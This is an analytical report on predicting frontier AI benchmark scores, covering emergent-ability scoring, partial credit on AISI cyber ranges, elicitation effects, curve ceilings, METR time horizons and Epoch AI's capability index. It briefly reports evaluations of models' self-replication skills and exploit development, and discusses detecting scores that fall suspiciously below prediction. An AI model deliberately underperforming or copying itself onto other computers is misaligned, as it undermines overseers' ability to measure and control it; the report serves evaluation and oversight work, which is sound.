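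Anthropic reran the test without the two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The improvement was real, but the original score probably made it look more abrupt than it was.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, in which scores were no better than guessing until models reached a certain size and then rose sharply. They recognised that the scoring might be partly responsible, since a test that demands an exact match gives no credit for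 a nearly correct answer. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because some multiple-choice scores jumped too.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) extended the scoring explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They use the same calculation as the 20-step example, in which a model's chance of getting a whole answer right is its chance of getting each token right, raised to the power of the answer's length. A smooth rise in the per-token chance can therefore produce a whole-answer score that stays near zero and then jumps.

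"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps can come from the scoring rule. When GPT-3 models' arithmetic was rescored by how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produced jumps on purpose in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly enough.

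Later work suggests that changing the score does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On several tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the models passed a certain threshold on that measure, even with continuous scores.

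In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that when one score jumps, another measure of the same performance often rises smoothly, which helps anyone trying to predict scores. But someone worried about attacks may care most about the all-or-nothing score, because an attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps has not taken over the network. An outside checker can also use the smooth measure only if the developer publishes it.

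### What partial credit recovers

The usual remedy is to give credit for each step a model completes. In the 20-step example, this removes the jump almost entirely. A model with an 80% chance of success at each step would complete an average of about 4 steps before its first failure. The average would be about 8 steps at 90%, 12 at 95% and 16 at 98%.

Counting partial progress helps on real tests too. On The Last Ones, AISI counts steps as well as complete runs, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps while the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Every model before Mythos Preview scored zero on complete runs, but their step counts differed widely. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes AISI's chart of steps against tokens, on which older models such as GPT-4o level off early and the newest ones are still climbing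 steeply past a million tokens.

Predicting complete runs from step counts is harder. If the 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the range 22% of the time, and one that averaged 22 steps would complete it 46% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview completed three. This is weak evidence, since a model with a 22% chance would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. Still, both models completed fewer runs than predicted, as they would if the later steps were harder.

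Other AISI tests show the same pattern. On a range with nine flags, AISI measured the first three separately. Models increasingly captured the easiest one but seldom the other two. AISI also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. In biology, models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a design task but had trouble assembling them in the right order.

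Partial credit can have a floor and a ceiling at once. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) had models attack 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component and scored them on a ladder of 16 capabilities. The lowest rungs require only that the model reach the faulty code, and the highest is full control. Eight publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw, which Lee and Brumley regard mostly as an exercise in reading the published fix. In the main set-up, none of the eight gained full control on any flaw, so neither rung could separate these models from one another. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41.

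Only the rungs in between could show differences among the public models, and averaging over the whole ladder dilutes those differences. The average also depends on how finely the designers divided each stage. Reaching the code and triggering the flaw account for 5 of the 16 capabilities, or 31% of the score, while the final stage accounts for 2, or 12.5%. A model that already had every other capability would gain only 12.5 points from the last two, though that change would matter most to a defender.

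Sometimes doing better at an early step leads to a worse result. In the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. Anthropic read a few transcripts and suspects that Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified those two flaws as the best candidates but could not turn them into attacks. Without them, it explored the other flaws more thoroughly and had more success. An outsider who gave credit for choosing the right flaw would have predicted a lower score after the two were removed.

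Using partial credit also depends on testers publishing it. AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs but did not report how many steps it averaged. Epoch AI scores ranges by average steps, so it left this result out of its combined cyber index.

### Scoring, elicitation or ability

A jump can come from the scoring, from better elicitation or from a real leap in ability, and a checker needs to know which in order to interpret it. A jump comes from the scoring if a finer measure of the same runs rises steadily. Scoring explains part of the jump on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6 while complete runs rose from none to three.

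Elicitation causes the jump when the same model does much better with more tokens, better tools or more attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven tests, including The Last Ones and 71 capture-the-flag tasks. On the five tests outside cybersecurity, they allowed ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A small budget can therefore keep a strong model's score near zero and hide its lead over a weaker one.

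Extra tokens can matter so much partly because gains at each step compound over a chain of steps. If the model that succeeds at 80% of steps can notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same 80% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1% to 44%.

Better tools can have a similar effect. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software and instructions around it, and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the new scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 reached the top rung on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, but fell just short on the same flaw in the standard set-up.

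The case for a real leap is strongest when the set-up stays the same and the finer measures jump too. ExploitBench comes closest to meeting both conditions. Lee and Brumley gave every model in the main comparison the same tools and 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use. Mythos Preview reached the top far more often and succeeded on several types of flaw, including one on which the public models had not even reached the middle rungs. AISI also saw behaviour on Zero Energy that was new to its ranges, with both Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools.

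Someone with only the published scores often cannot make these distinctions, and even a model's name can be ambiguous. Two versions of Mythos Preview were tested on The Last Ones. The first completed 3 of 10 runs and the newer one completed 6 of 10. If both had the same underlying success rate, the newer one would do at least that much better by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first had not, so AISI reasonably concluded that it was stronger. Anyone using a general capability index to predict a single score for "Claude Mythos Preview" would need to find out which version produced each result before calling either one an anomaly.

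## How well can a curve fitted to past scores predict the next one?

A fitted curve predicts the next score fairly well when earlier models' scores are spread across the middle of a test's range and the new model is only a little stronger than those models. In one set of backtests, the best methods typically missed by 7 to 10 percentage points. Predictions are much less reliable when all the earlier scores are near the floor, because such scores give almost no information about where the curve will level off.

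### Three curves for the same scores

The simplest choice is a straight line. Suppose models of ability 140, 145 and 150 score 27%, 50% and 73%, as they would on the imaginary test with difficulty 145 and slope 0.2. A straight line through those points predicts 119% for a model of ability 160, while the logistic formula gives 95%. The line and the formula hardly differ over a few points of ability in the middle of the range.

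The second choice is a straight line through the log-odds of the scores. This is the same as a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, so it never predicts an impossible score, and it has only two unknowns (difficulty and slope). But a score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to adjust it first, for instance by adding half a success and half a failure. With this adjustment, 0 successes in 10 attempts gives log-odds of −3.0 and 0 in 1,000 gives −7.6, so the line depends on how many attempts the tester made. Fitting the curve directly to the counts of right and wrong answers avoids the problem.

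Noise in the log-odds also grows near the floor. On a test of 322 questions, going from 3 right answers to 4 moves the log-odds by 0.29, about 23 times as much as going from 161 to 162. If the fit gives every score equal weight, a few lucky answers by weak models can change the slope of the fitted line.

The third choice is a logistic curve that can level off anywhere:

score = lower limit + (upper limit − lower limit) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − midpoint)))

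The midpoint is the ability at which the score is halfway between the two limits. When the limits are 0% and 100%, the midpoint equals the difficulty. This curve can describe many more tests, but it has four unknowns, and some sets of scores cannot determine all four.

### Where the limits come from

The lower limit usually follows from the test's format, like the 25% that guessing earns on four-option questions. Leaving it out of the curve makes predictions much worse. Suppose three models score 25.75%, 26.5% and 28% at abilities 130, 135 and 140. A straight line through the log-odds of these raw scores predicts 34% at ability 165. As shares of the range from 25% to 100%, the same scores are 1%, 2% and 4%. A line through the log-odds of those shares, converted back to a raw score, predicts 69% at ability 165.

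On a multiple-choice test, an analyst can set the curve's lower limit to the guessing rate in advance instead of estimating it. But a model that refuses some questions can score below that rate, and a weak model that can rule out one obviously wrong option will score above it.

The upper limit is harder to know. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists human error in labelling the correct answers among the reasons test scores misrepresent ability. If 8% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 92%.

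Assuming a limit of 100% on such a test produces false alarms. If the imaginary test has an upper limit of 92%, a model of ability 165 should score 90.3%, but a checker who believes the limit is 100% expects 98.2%. The residual is −7.9 percentage points. From this score, the checker would infer an ability of about 156, nearly 9 points too low, even though the model did not underperform.

### Why scores near the floor cannot fix the ceiling

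Suppose three models of ability 130, 135 and 140 score 1%, 2% and 4%, and someone wants to predict the score of a model of ability 165.

If the upper limit is 100%, the log-odds of the three scores are −4.60, −3.89 and −3.18, rising by about 0.71 for every 5 points of ability. Ability 165 is five such steps above 140, so the predicted log-odds are −3.18 + 5 × 0.71, or about 0.37, which corresponds to a score of 59%.

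If the upper limit is 30%, the scores are 3.3%, 6.7% and 13.3% of that limit. Their log-odds are −3.37, −2.64 and −1.87, rising by about 0.75 per step. Five more steps at that rate give predicted log-odds of −1.87 + 5 × 0.75 = 1.88, which is 87% of the limit, or a score of 26%.

| Ability | Curve that tops out at 100% | Curve that tops out at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 135 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
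| 140 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 145 | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| 150 | 14.6% | 12.2% |
| 155 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 165 | 59.0% | 26.0% |

At the three known abilities, the curves differ by less than 0.02 percentage points. Chance alone moves a 2% score on a 322-question test by about 0.8 points either way. The test would need roughly half a million questions to reduce that noise to 0.02 points.

The cause is in the formula. Far below the midpoint, with a lower limit of zero, it simplifies to

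score ≈ upper limit × exp(slope × (ability − midpoint))

Lowering a curve's ceiling makes every predicted score smaller, and lowering its midpoint makes every predicted score larger, so the two changes can cancel out. Here, moving the midpoint from about 162 to about 153 makes up for the lower ceiling. A straight line fitted to the three raw scores predicts 11%, but it fits them visibly worse than the two curves do.

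A fourth model of ability 155 would distinguish the curves, since their predictions there are 8 percentage points apart and the noise on 322 questions is about 2.4 points. This would help a forecaster more than someone checking a developer's report, because a fourth score of 18% could mean either that the test has a low ceiling or that the developer elicited the model badly. A reported score of 26% for a model of ability 165 would match one curve exactly, but the other curve predicts that score for a model of ability 155.

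If any model honestly scores 40%, no matter who tested it, the ceiling can't be 30%, but no number of low scores can rule out a ceiling of 100%. Until some model gets a high score, the cautious approach is to fit a curve with each ceiling and treat a reported score as suspicious only if it falls clearly below the lower prediction, which here means well under 26%.

### Estimated ceilings on real tests

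In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted curves to the best score so far on five well-known tests, using models released from 2019 to 2025. The candidates included a straight line, a logistic curve with limits estimated from the data, and a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped and approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor. Krakauer chose among them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, and analysts usually treat a difference of less than 2 as too small to favour either curve.

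| Test | Subject | Data points | Best curve | Estimated ceiling | Lead over next-best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 10 | Straight line | – | 0.8 |
| MATH | Harder maths | 9 | Straight line | – | 7.5 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 0.1 |

A ceiling of 104% is impossible, and Krakauer took it to mean that HumanEval had not yet saturated. Capping the estimate at 100% would hide the fact that ten data points did not determine the ceiling. The estimate could just as easily have been too low, and a ceiling of 90% would have looked reasonable.

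The ceilings of 94% and 92% look more believable because faulty questions could explain them, but the table only weakly supports the particular curves. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic and Gompertz curves both beat the straight line by about 13, so the scores clearly bend, but the two curves fit about equally well. On MATH, the straight line clearly fit best, though it must eventually fail because scores cannot pass 100%.

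These curves plot scores against release date instead of ability. A checker fitting a curve would face the same difficulty, with seven to ten data points to estimate up to four unknowns.

### A forecast of Cybench scores

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which included forecasts for dates that have since passed. They first compared six methods on 38 models and six ordinary tests. Each method started from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods used a logistic curve to predict a score directly from that input. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score. One such measure was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The other was the first principal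 component, the single number that best summarises a model's scores across several tests.

To backtest the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a kind of average miss in which large misses count for more, for the best models of their time. The errors are in percentage points.

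| Route to the predicted score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The outside check is somewhat easier than this, because the checker knows the new model's general ability instead of having to forecast it. Pimpale and colleagues tested only the step from general ability to score, on all models, and found an error of 6.8 points when they measured ability by the first principal component and 8.0 points when they used the Elo rating. All of these errors come from short forecasts, some only two months ahead.

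They then forecast scores on harder tests in which models act as agents and use tools. These included Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of software problems. Almost every leading model had an Elo rating, so they forecast Elo from release date and then test scores from Elo. They ran 17 models on both tests with a deliberately simple set-up: two command shells, a file editor, and at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The low-elicitation forecast used only the scores from these runs, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best publicly reported scores.

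| Test | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date of a 90% score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Low | 55% | June 2027 | – |
| Cybench | High | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |

Cybench scores rose faster than forecast. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% in April 2026, eight months before the central forecast date for 90% and in the first month of the forecast interval. A logistic curve through the two high-elicitation forecasts, 66% in January and 90% in December, gives about 75% for April, so the forecast was about 25 points too low if the two results are comparable.

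Anthropic's score is not quite comparable with the forecast, because Anthropic left out five of the 40 tasks. Failing all five would have lowered the score to 87.5%, still 12 points above the curve, and solving one of them would have kept it at 90%. Anthropic also used its own set-up and a corrected grader. These differences could explain part of the gap, but even a score of 87.5% would miss the forecast by more than the typical backtest error.

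Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Most of their models dated from before developers began training models to reason at length when answering, and their method did not account for this change. The low and high forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart, against 33 for SWE-bench Verified, and they suggested that people had put far less work into getting good Cybench scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one. The "high-elicitation" forecast for Cybench therefore probably reflected models that nobody had yet elicited well.

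The evidence for SWE-bench Verified is thinner because it comes from one forum comment. In a thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, Aaron Staley put the best score at 75% around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, up from about 64% in the spring. A steady rise in log-odds from 64% in April 2025 to the forecast of 87% in January 2026 would reach 76% in August. Progress was therefore roughly on track for the high-elicitation forecast with five months left. This weakly supports the idea that the method did better where earlier testers had already worked hard on elicitation.

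The assumed ceiling does not explain the Cybench miss. Pimpale and colleagues fixed the upper limit at 100% for both tests, and Mythos Preview later solved every task that Anthropic ran. But they calculated the intervals by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data with the same ceiling each time, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about the ceiling. On a third test, RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks, they set the ceiling at the test designers' estimate of the best possible result, 1.67 times the expert baseline. Even with the ceiling fixed, the interval for when models would match the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

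The forecast could also have gone wrong at either of its two steps. General ability may have risen faster than the trend in Elo ratings, or Cybench scores may have risen faster than expected from Elo ratings. Only the second error would affect an outside check of a new model's score.

### The dispute over time horizons

The ceiling problem also appears in METR's well-known trend in AI time horizons. METR estimates a model's time horizon from its success on software tasks of different lengths. In March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

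In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve, with its ceiling estimated from the data, to the results of 15 models that METR had classed as the state of the art. Growth on the fitted curve starts to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

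That comparison favours the logistic curve, which has one more parameter than the exponential. Ge and colleagues also fitted the logistic curve to minimise the same error they were comparing, while METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. They measured both errors on the same AI models they had used for fitting. They acknowledged these problems and said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast.

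METR takes the opposing view in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It had seen no sign of growth slowing, and the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. METR warns that if a logistic curve is fitted to data from its left side alone, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (the levels at which the curve flattens). The two curves for scores of 1%, 2% and 4% show the same problem on a smaller scale.

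METR's estimates soon rose well above the ceiling implied by the logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's first estimates were about 1.5 hours for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 2.3 hours for GPT-5, released that August, so a turning point between those dates implies a ceiling of roughly 3 to 4.6 hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though Ge and colleagues' list of models ended just before it. In February 2026, eleven days after the date on their paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. In March it corrected a mistake in its analysis and put that model's time horizon at about 12 hours.

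Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which treats ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason, each following its own logistic curve. They estimated the turning points at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This model agreed closely with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of such curves, with evenly spaced turning points, grows rapidly while some of the curves are still rising and flattens only after the last turning point. A long exponential record therefore cannot show that growth will continue, since past growth may have depended on one breakthrough after another.

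In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the original trend. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. These results are strong evidence against a turning point in mid-2025. They also do not support the predicted levelling-off after July 2026, though little time has passed since then. They do not affect Ge and colleagues' general argument that growth could stop later.

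### Which exponential?

Forecasters who agree that growth is exponential still have to choose which years to fit. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January with a larger set of tasks, and its doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. The last column of the next table extends each trend for one year from Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a time horizon of 5.3 hours on the revised tasks.

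| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Prediction for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

All three predictions come from much the same data and the same kind of curve, yet the highest is nearly five times the lowest. The 27 hours that METR reported falls between the first two. The comparison is rough, because the November figure comes from different tasks. Going from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year would mean one doubling about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months, so the old and new tasks probably give different readings.

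Ajeya Cotra allowed for this uncertainty and did fairly well. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case recent growth was faster than the trend. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative because of Opus 4.6 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The time horizon reported in November was 27 hours, close to the original median.

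The estimate for Opus 4.6 was a poor basis for revising a forecast, because METR's tasks had also developed a ceiling effect. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wide enough to fit both a logistic curve levelling off at 10 hours and an exponential passing 40. The model succeeded at most of the tasks, and few were long enough to show where it would start to fail. In January, METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but had measured human completion times for only five of the 31. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

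Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend in time horizons than for individual models' time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because multiplying every time horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the slope.

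The choice of scale may matter more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models without using METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Estimated difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

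METR's revised estimate for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, is 3.5 minutes, and its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is 60 minutes. Models crossed most of the flat stretch between those dates, so some of the rapid growth in the fits that start in 2023 or 2024 may come from the scale rather than from faster improvement. If the scale were the main cause, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but the doubling time METR reported in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown.

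## How well does a general capability index predict biology and cyber scores?

A general capability index predicts scores on ordinary tests with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Its accuracy in predicting dangerous biology and cyber scores is less clear, because published comparisons include few tests of those skills. An outside checker reads a model's ability from the index, whereas Pimpale and colleagues had to forecast it for Cybench, but the index also has errors.

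### How Epoch AI builds the index

The ECI starts as a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 tests. Most of the table is empty because nobody runs every model on every test.

Epoch AI fits the logistic formula to the scores in the table, estimating one ability for each model and one difficulty and one slope for each test. It has to estimate them together because a score of 40% is little evidence of a model's ability unless the test's difficulty is known, and that difficulty can only be estimated from the scores of models whose ability is known.

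Models that took several tests make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. Suppose three tests all have a slope of 0.2. Model A scores 73% on test 2 and model B scores 50%, so A is about 5 points more capable. If A also scores 50% on test 1 and B scores 50% on test 3, then test 1 is about 5 points harder than test 3, although neither model took both. Epoch AI calls this "stitching" tests together.

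The predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would not change them. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as reference points. It refits the whole table as new scores arrive, which can slightly change a model's index even if its own scores stay the same, so anyone checking a prediction should record which version of the index it used.

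Slopes vary a lot between tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

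Real scores scatter around these curves, and Epoch AI assumes that the scatter shrinks near 0% and 100%. Its formula for the standard deviation, the usual size of the scatter, is

standard deviation = 2 × *s* × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

where *s* is the test's standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If *s* is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 4.4 points at an expected score of 95% and 2.0 points at 99%. A score 5 points below its prediction is therefore ordinary in the middle of the range and surprising near the top.

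Epoch AI models the scatter with a beta distribution, which cannot produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI enters 0% as 0.1% and 100% as 99.9%. The choice of these values matters because the logistic curve is so flat near its ends that small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. On a test with difficulty 145 and slope 0.2, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability of about 180 and a score of 99% to an ability of 168. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that a model's other scores reduce the effect on its index but don't remove it.

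### What changed since the 2025 version

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which covered less than a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They used least squares, which chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A 3-point gap therefore counts the same whether the expected score is 50% or 99%.

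Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best one, and lets each test have its own amount of noise. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. Anyone checking the index from outside needs those estimates, because whether a residual is too large depends on how uncertain the prediction was.

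Neither version establishes much about the shape of the curve near its ends. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line capped at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. (R² is the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) The two shapes differ most near the floor and the ceiling. Under the straight line, any model far above the test's difficulty is predicted to score exactly 100%.

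### How well the index predicts ordinary tests

Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores on each test. The average R² was 0.71 for tests with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, these values correspond to typical errors of about 13 and 11 points. Across the whole dataset, the logistic model's mean squared error implies a typical error of about 10 points, somewhat worse than the 7 to 8 points Pimpale and colleagues found for the step of their method that predicts scores from ability.

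R² depends on how widely the models' scores vary, so it can overstate how useful the index would be to a checker. Errors of 11 points are small relative to a 25-point spread. Among leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of only 8 points, the same errors would obscure the differences the checker wants to examine.

Epoch AI found a similar effect in rank correlations, which measure how far two tests put models in the same order. The median correlation between two tests was 0.73, rising to 0.79 for tests in the same category and falling to 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch AI cautioned that a wide range of release dates pushes these numbers up, because almost any test ranks a 2025 model above one from 2019. The categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for biology or cybersecurity, so 0.68 is probably the better guide for a test of dangerous skills.

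The ECI itself had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the tests, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. This is partly circular, since each test's scores helped set the index. As a fairer check, Ho and colleagues used the index to predict METR's time horizons, which it does not include. They fitted a straight line between the ability estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, kept the rest for validation, and reported an R² of 0.85. The median was 0.62 among the 18 individual tests with enough data for the same exercise, so combining tests clearly helped. Scores on SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than guessing the average, although METR's tasks are also largely software work.

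The idea is slightly older than the ECI. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) summarised the scores of 77 open models on standard tests with a few numbers per model. One number explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three explained about 97%. The paper called the resulting curves observational scaling laws because they came from scores of existing models instead of a costly series of training runs.

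Ruan and colleagues then used these summary numbers to predict harder skills. With data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks. Programming ability mattered most in the prediction. This is encouraging for cyber tests, which also involve long sequences of actions and coding, but it suggests that a single average of all skills is not the best basis for predicting cyber scores.

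### Developers specialise

Some of the errors vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than Ho and colleagues predicted, and models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues called this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images.

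Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar result using a different method, principal component analysis. The first component, a general average of the scores, captured about half the variation. The second gave positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness". This component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI filled many gaps in the table with estimates from similar models before running the analysis.

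The same article describes two possible reasons why one component captures so much. A single underlying ability might govern all the tests, or the abilities might be separate and the scores rise together only because developers work to improve each one. Either would produce much the same table of scores. But if the abilities are separate, a model whose developer put no work into biology could score far below the index's prediction without deliberately underperforming, and a checker would flag the developer for a low score on something it never trained the model to do.

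Specialisation can also hide weak elicitation. If a developer's models are better at hacking than their general index implies, a weakly elicited cyber score could still match the prediction. Comparing a model with the same developer's earlier models would help detect this, unless the developer had elicited those badly too.

Optimising for well-known tests also makes the predicted biology or cyber score too high, because it raises a model's index without raising the skills that other tests measure. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Ho and colleagues looked for the effect by estimating abilities separately from tests that developers had reported and tests that they had not. Abilities came out 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, which is about a fifth of the 0.55 units that leading models gain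 in a year. The difference was not statistically significant, but they had only 9 tests of one kind and 10 of the other.

### Indexes with several axes

An index can describe each model by several abilities instead of one. Each test then has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum goes into the logistic curve. For example, a cyber test might have a weight of 0.15 on agentic skill (working through long tasks with tools) and 0.05 on scientific knowledge, with a difficulty of 150 on both.

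| Model | Agentic skill | Scientific knowledge | Average | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 140 | 150 | 73% |
| B | 140 | 160 | 150 | 27% |

An index that averaged the two abilities would predict 50% for both models, so A's honest score would look 23 points too high and B's 23 points too low.

Researchers have extended the ECI to four axes, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The biology and chemistry questions of WMDP fell on the science axis, along with graduate-level science questions and research-level maths. So a model's scores on ordinary science tests should be a reasonable guide to its textbook knowledge of biology. They may be a poorer guide to its scores on SecureBio's questions about laboratory troubleshooting or on hacking tests that run for hours, which are more like the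 long agentic tasks.

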